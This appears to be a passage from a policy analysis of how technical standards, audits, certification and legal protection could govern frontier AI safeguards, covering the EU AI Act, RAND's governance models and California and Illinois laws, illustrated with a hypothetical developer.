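Even a perfectly balanced committee could be challenged on its authority to make political choices. The EU leaves those choices to lawmakers and technical details to standards bodies, a division it designed for products such as toys and building materials. The AI Act strains this division. Gornet and Maxwell observe in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that it is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, although they also see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

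Engineers can measure how often a CV-sorting tool rejects women and men with the same qualifications, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how large a gap the law should tolerate. Frontier safeguards raise the same problem with more at stake. In the hypothetical safety case, releasing a model added 100 expected deaths a year. Experts can dispute how the developer reached that estimate, but officials whom voters can remove should decide whether the model's benefits justify the deaths.

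The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, proposed two ways to return such choices to public institutions. The European Commission could write common specifications for safety and fundamental rights concerns that the standards miss, and a new benchmarking institute could address the questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Article 41 already provides a legal basis for common specifications, but in February 2026 the Commission was not planning to use it. The benchmarking institute would give the Commission a test that did not come from the companies, if it could attract people who might earn far more at a developer.

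The main counterargument is that lawmakers have had the chance to set a limit on acceptable risk and have avoided it. If standards bodies aren't allowed to set one and lawmakers won't, each developer will keep choosing its own, which is worse for the public than a committee's imperfect compromise. A workable division would have a public body set the limit, even roughly, and a committee with plenty of industry experts write the test. The committee could require a filter to withstand a certain attack for 40 days, but the public body should decide whether 100 deaths a year are acceptable.

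### Using the answer in a dispute

Suppose the Commission eventually cites a standard for misuse filters, and the official learns that Aldermoor's head of safety helped write it. The standard tests how a model answers single questions, and Aldermoor's filter does well on those but badly in long conversations. The official can't use the committee's membership as grounds to deny Aldermoor the presumption of conformity. She could ask her government to object to the standard, but that would take time, and she would need to show that the standard falls short of the law, not just that Aldermoor's head of safety had a conflict of interest.

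The presumption of conformity applies only to the parts of the legal duty that the standard covers, and this standard doesn't cover long conversations. She can ask Aldermoor for separate evidence about them, which is quicker and doesn't require accusing anyone.

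## Choosing how a standard binds: disclosure, audit, certification or state approval

In that dispute the official had to accept whatever the standard covered, because the law gave Aldermoor a presumption of conformity. Lawmakers could instead have used the same standard but required Aldermoor to publish an account of how it uses it, to pay an auditor to check, or to get a regulator's approval first.

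Aldermoor has every measure on RAND's SL3 list except the restricted interface. Depending on how the law uses the list, Aldermoor could face no consequences for that gap, lose a contract, or lose its permission to train models.

### RAND's four models

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways to get American developers to adopt common security standards. It draws on interviews and on the security rules of other American industries.

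| Model | Who sets the level | Who checks | What failure costs | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A federal regulator, under a new law | Government inspectors and testers | Fines, suspended operations, public naming | Nuclear power, chemical plants |
| Authorisation for federal use | A federal office | An accredited assessor, then the office | Loss of federal customers | Cloud services and defence contractors |
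| Industry certification | A consortium's standards committee | Accredited auditors, then a consortium committee | Loss of the certificate, public naming | Payment cards, the early rules for the electricity grid |
| Self-regulation with government support | Each developer | Mostly the developer | Whatever customers and investors impose | Free government attack tests for defence contractors |

Under the first model, the regulator would sort developers by the computing power they use for training. Those using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend their models against attacks by states and let the government carry out test attacks on their systems. Computing power is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger. At the rate training methods improved between 2012 and 2023, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of the computing power.

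If the regulator treated Aldermoor's missing interface as a critical failure, Aldermoor might get 30 days to fix it. In RAND's example, fines for critical violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, but the total can't exceed 2% of annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $600 million, the cap would be $12 million, which the fines would reach within a day. The regulator's power to halt training or release would be a greater threat to such a company.

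Under the second model, a developer that wants federal customers hires an accredited assessor and submits a security plan. The required protection depends on the data. In RAND's example, it ranges from SL1–3 for personnel records to SL5 for Top Secret material, so the top tier might have no qualifying developers at first. The missing interface would affect Aldermoor only if it wanted to sell to federal agencies.

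A consortium could suspend Aldermoor's certificate, but only if Aldermoor had chosen to join. Under self-regulation, the government would offer intelligence about attackers, help with vetting staff, and simulated attacks, but Aldermoor could decline all of it.

Mitch and colleagues rate government enforcement highest for security and self-regulation lowest, and the burden on industry decreases in roughly the same order. These ratings are reasoned judgements, because the researchers had too little public data to establish which existing regime produces the best security.

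### How the precedents failed

The history of the US electricity grid shows the risk of relying on a consortium. An industry body ran voluntary reliability rules for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. The body itself asked for legal powers, which Congress granted in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout.

Self-certification has a worse record. The Department of Defense used to let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity requirements. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found missing multifactor authentication and poor protection of sensitive information. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract. American health regulators found widespread non-compliance once they began auditing hospitals and insurers on their own initiative.

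Outside checks also fail when the checker is weak. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used for payment card security found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. By contrast, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies took so long over its checks that some agencies used services it hadn't authorised.

Frontier AI developers are easier to inspect because there are so few of them. The American health rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point 60 investigators enforced them. A regulator of frontier AI could visit every developer each year, although it would still need staff who can break a misuse filter.

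### California's SB 53: promises with a penalty

California's first frontier AI law is close to self-regulation, but it requires developers to do what they say they will do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and reviewing whether safeguards are adequate before deciding to release a model.

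The law requires a description, so a developer could probably satisfy the item on standards by writing that it follows ISO 27001 and considers SL3 unsuitable. An official who thinks SL3 is essential would have no grounds under that item to penalize the developer.

Once the framework is public, however, the developer must comply with it. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about compliance. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expects to miss a promise can withdraw it first.

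### Illinois's SB 315: an annual audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

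Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditor examines "model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a judgement on adequacy. But DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* concludes that the auditor verifies whether a developer followed its own published framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. The wording DLA Piper quotes supports this narrower reading. An auditor will have to look at the safeguards, but will compare them with what the developer promised.

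The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditing standards cover matters such as how to gather evidence and stay independent, not how many jailbreaks a filter may let through, but an official could easily mistake the phrase for an external safety standard.

Within that scope, the audit has some force. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also have technical expertise in AI safety. The public gets only a high-level summary, within 30 days. Penalties for violating the law are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

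### California's SB 813 and AB 1405: verification without immunity

In September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws, both on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organisations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess but bars fees that depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one, and the office of the bill's author, Senator McNerney, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework".

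Earlier drafts of SB 813 were far more ambitious, and people may still cite them by mistake. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. The final text includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

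Only one sentence remains, and it applies to lawsuits over harm caused by AI. Under it, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can use this as evidence, but the burden of proof doesn't move, and a victim can still win. The sentence applies whether or not the developer passed the audit, so a victim could presumably rely on a bad report and a developer on a good one. The law also creates no liability merely for failing to follow a standard.

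Under SB 813, each applicant to become a verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could test Aldermoor's filter differently and reach opposite results. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards. Those groups could produce a threshold for adequacy that is independent of the verifiers, but the law doesn't require the agency to set one.

From 1 January 2029, the companion law allows only registered auditors to sell audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't assess its own work for a client or assign staff who were responsible there for the matters being audited in the previous 12 months. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. They must report whether the company followed its internal safety rules and what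 the audit did not examine. The law gives the audited company no legal protection.

### Two audits of Aldermoor

Suppose Aldermoor is large enough for the Illinois law to apply. In its published framework, the company promises to encrypt the weights, require two approvals each time someone accesses them, stop at least 95% of harmful requests in its own test, and run agents in a sandbox with no open route to the internet.

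The Illinois auditor inspects the encryption, samples 50 access records and finds two approvals on each. In testing, the filter again stops 99 of 100 requests, and the sandbox settings match the promise. Aldermoor passes on all three safeguards.

A cautious customer hires a second auditor, who applies levels set by outside parties to the same safeguards that passed the first audit. The weights fail SL3 because the interface is missing. If the auditor runs the attacks in FAR.AI's minimal standard and finds four universal jailbreaks, the filter fails too. The sandbox has no agreed level, so the auditor can only report what the test found.

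An audit of promises can also reward the less careful company. If Aldermoor had promised SL3, it would have broken its framework and could face a fine. A rival that promised only SL1 and delivered it would get a clean report despite much weaker security. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants developers to publish concrete frameworks so that the Illinois audit works, but a company's lawyers have good reason to advise against concrete ones.

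Checking whether companies keep their promises is still worthwhile, since the defence contractors showed that companies often miss requirements they claim to meet. It is also the only audit possible where no outside level exists. Lawmakers could improve it with little added burden by requiring each framework to name the outside level it aims for or state that there is none. The Illinois auditor would then have to check Aldermoor's weights against SL3 or report that Aldermoor had chosen something lower.

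### What legal protection buys

There was a serious argument for the immunity that California dropped. Following a voluntary standard costs money, which rivals can save by ignoring it. If conforming protects companies from losing a lawsuit, more will conform, and they will know in advance what the law expects. Immunity would matter most for an industry consortium, which otherwise has little to offer its members.

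Once a company conforms, immunity weakens its incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that Aldermoor meets the standard and still has a 2% chance each year of an accident with $1 billion in damages. Without immunity, its expected liability is $20 million a year. A safeguard that the standard doesn't require would cost $5 million a year and halve the chance of an accident. This would save Aldermoor $10 million a year in expected damages, so the safeguard is worth buying. With full immunity, it would save Aldermoor nothing, although it would still reduce the public's expected losses by $10 million a year.

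Liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns. No developer could pay for a pandemic, and a still larger disaster would cost it no more. Immunity therefore weakens the incentive to prevent the worst harms less than these figures suggest. It has a larger effect on the incentive to prevent a cyberattack whose damages the company could afford to pay.

Legal protection for following a standard also covers companies when the standard is wrong. In the earlier example, the standard for misuse filters tested single questions and ignored long conversations. With full immunity, the victims of an attack planned in a long conversation would have no claim, even if they could prove that Aldermoor knew about the weakness. Companies that had built their filters to the faulty test would also have a reason to oppose correcting it, because they would lose their protection until they rebuilt the filters.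 Even without that opposition, outdated text can stay in place for a long time. A government review in 2020 found that the cybersecurity guidance for American chemical plants had not been updated for more than a decade.

### Limiting the protection

Lawmakers can make the protection rebuttable, as the EU's presumption of conformity is. In the example, if a court would set the protection aside in a fraction q of cases, the extra safeguard saves Aldermoor q × $10 million, so it is worth its $5 million cost only if q is more than one half. If victims can rarely afford the experts they need to prove a filter inadequate, rebuttable protection will work much like immunity. Lawmakers could address this by withdrawing the protection from any developer that knew of a flaw and did not fix it, and by giving claimants access to the developer's test records.

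An expiry date makes companies seek a new assessment. In RAND's scheme for federal use, an authorisation might last two years, with a new assessment after any major change to the model. Reassessment after major changes is more useful for frontier safeguards than a fixed expiry date, because models change quickly. But neither would catch a new jailbreak that appears a week after the assessment, so the authorisation should also lapse if the developer doesn't fix a serious flaw within a set time.

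The expiry date must apply to the company's protection, not to the regulator's powers. The legal authority for the American chemical plant programme, for example, expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce the rules.

A regulator can also have the power to withdraw recognition from a standard that has stopped working. California's SB 53 provides a small example in its rules on incident reporting. A state office may designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules counts as complying with the state's reporting duties to the extent that it does follow them, and it breaks state law if it doesn't. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rules become too weak.

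That design is sound, but incident reporting is an easy case, because a 30-day deadline is plainly weaker than California's 15 days. To withdraw a standard for misuse filters in time, the office would need people who follow new attacks closely and are willing to tell several large companies that their certificates no longer protect them. The EU gives its authorities a comparable power to act against a high-risk system that complies with the law but is still dangerous, and using that power takes the same skills.

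The amount of protection should therefore depend on how good the standard is. For Aldermoor's weights, a lawmaker could reasonably offer rebuttable protection for meeting SL3, since detailed controls exist and an auditor can check them. Passing a public jailbreak test should count only as evidence, as under SB 813, because a better attack may appear next month. The sandbox has no agreed level to conform to, so there is no basis for protection yet. A single certificate covering all three should give a separate result for each. Otherwise, Aldermoor may claim protection for its sandbox because its encryption is good.
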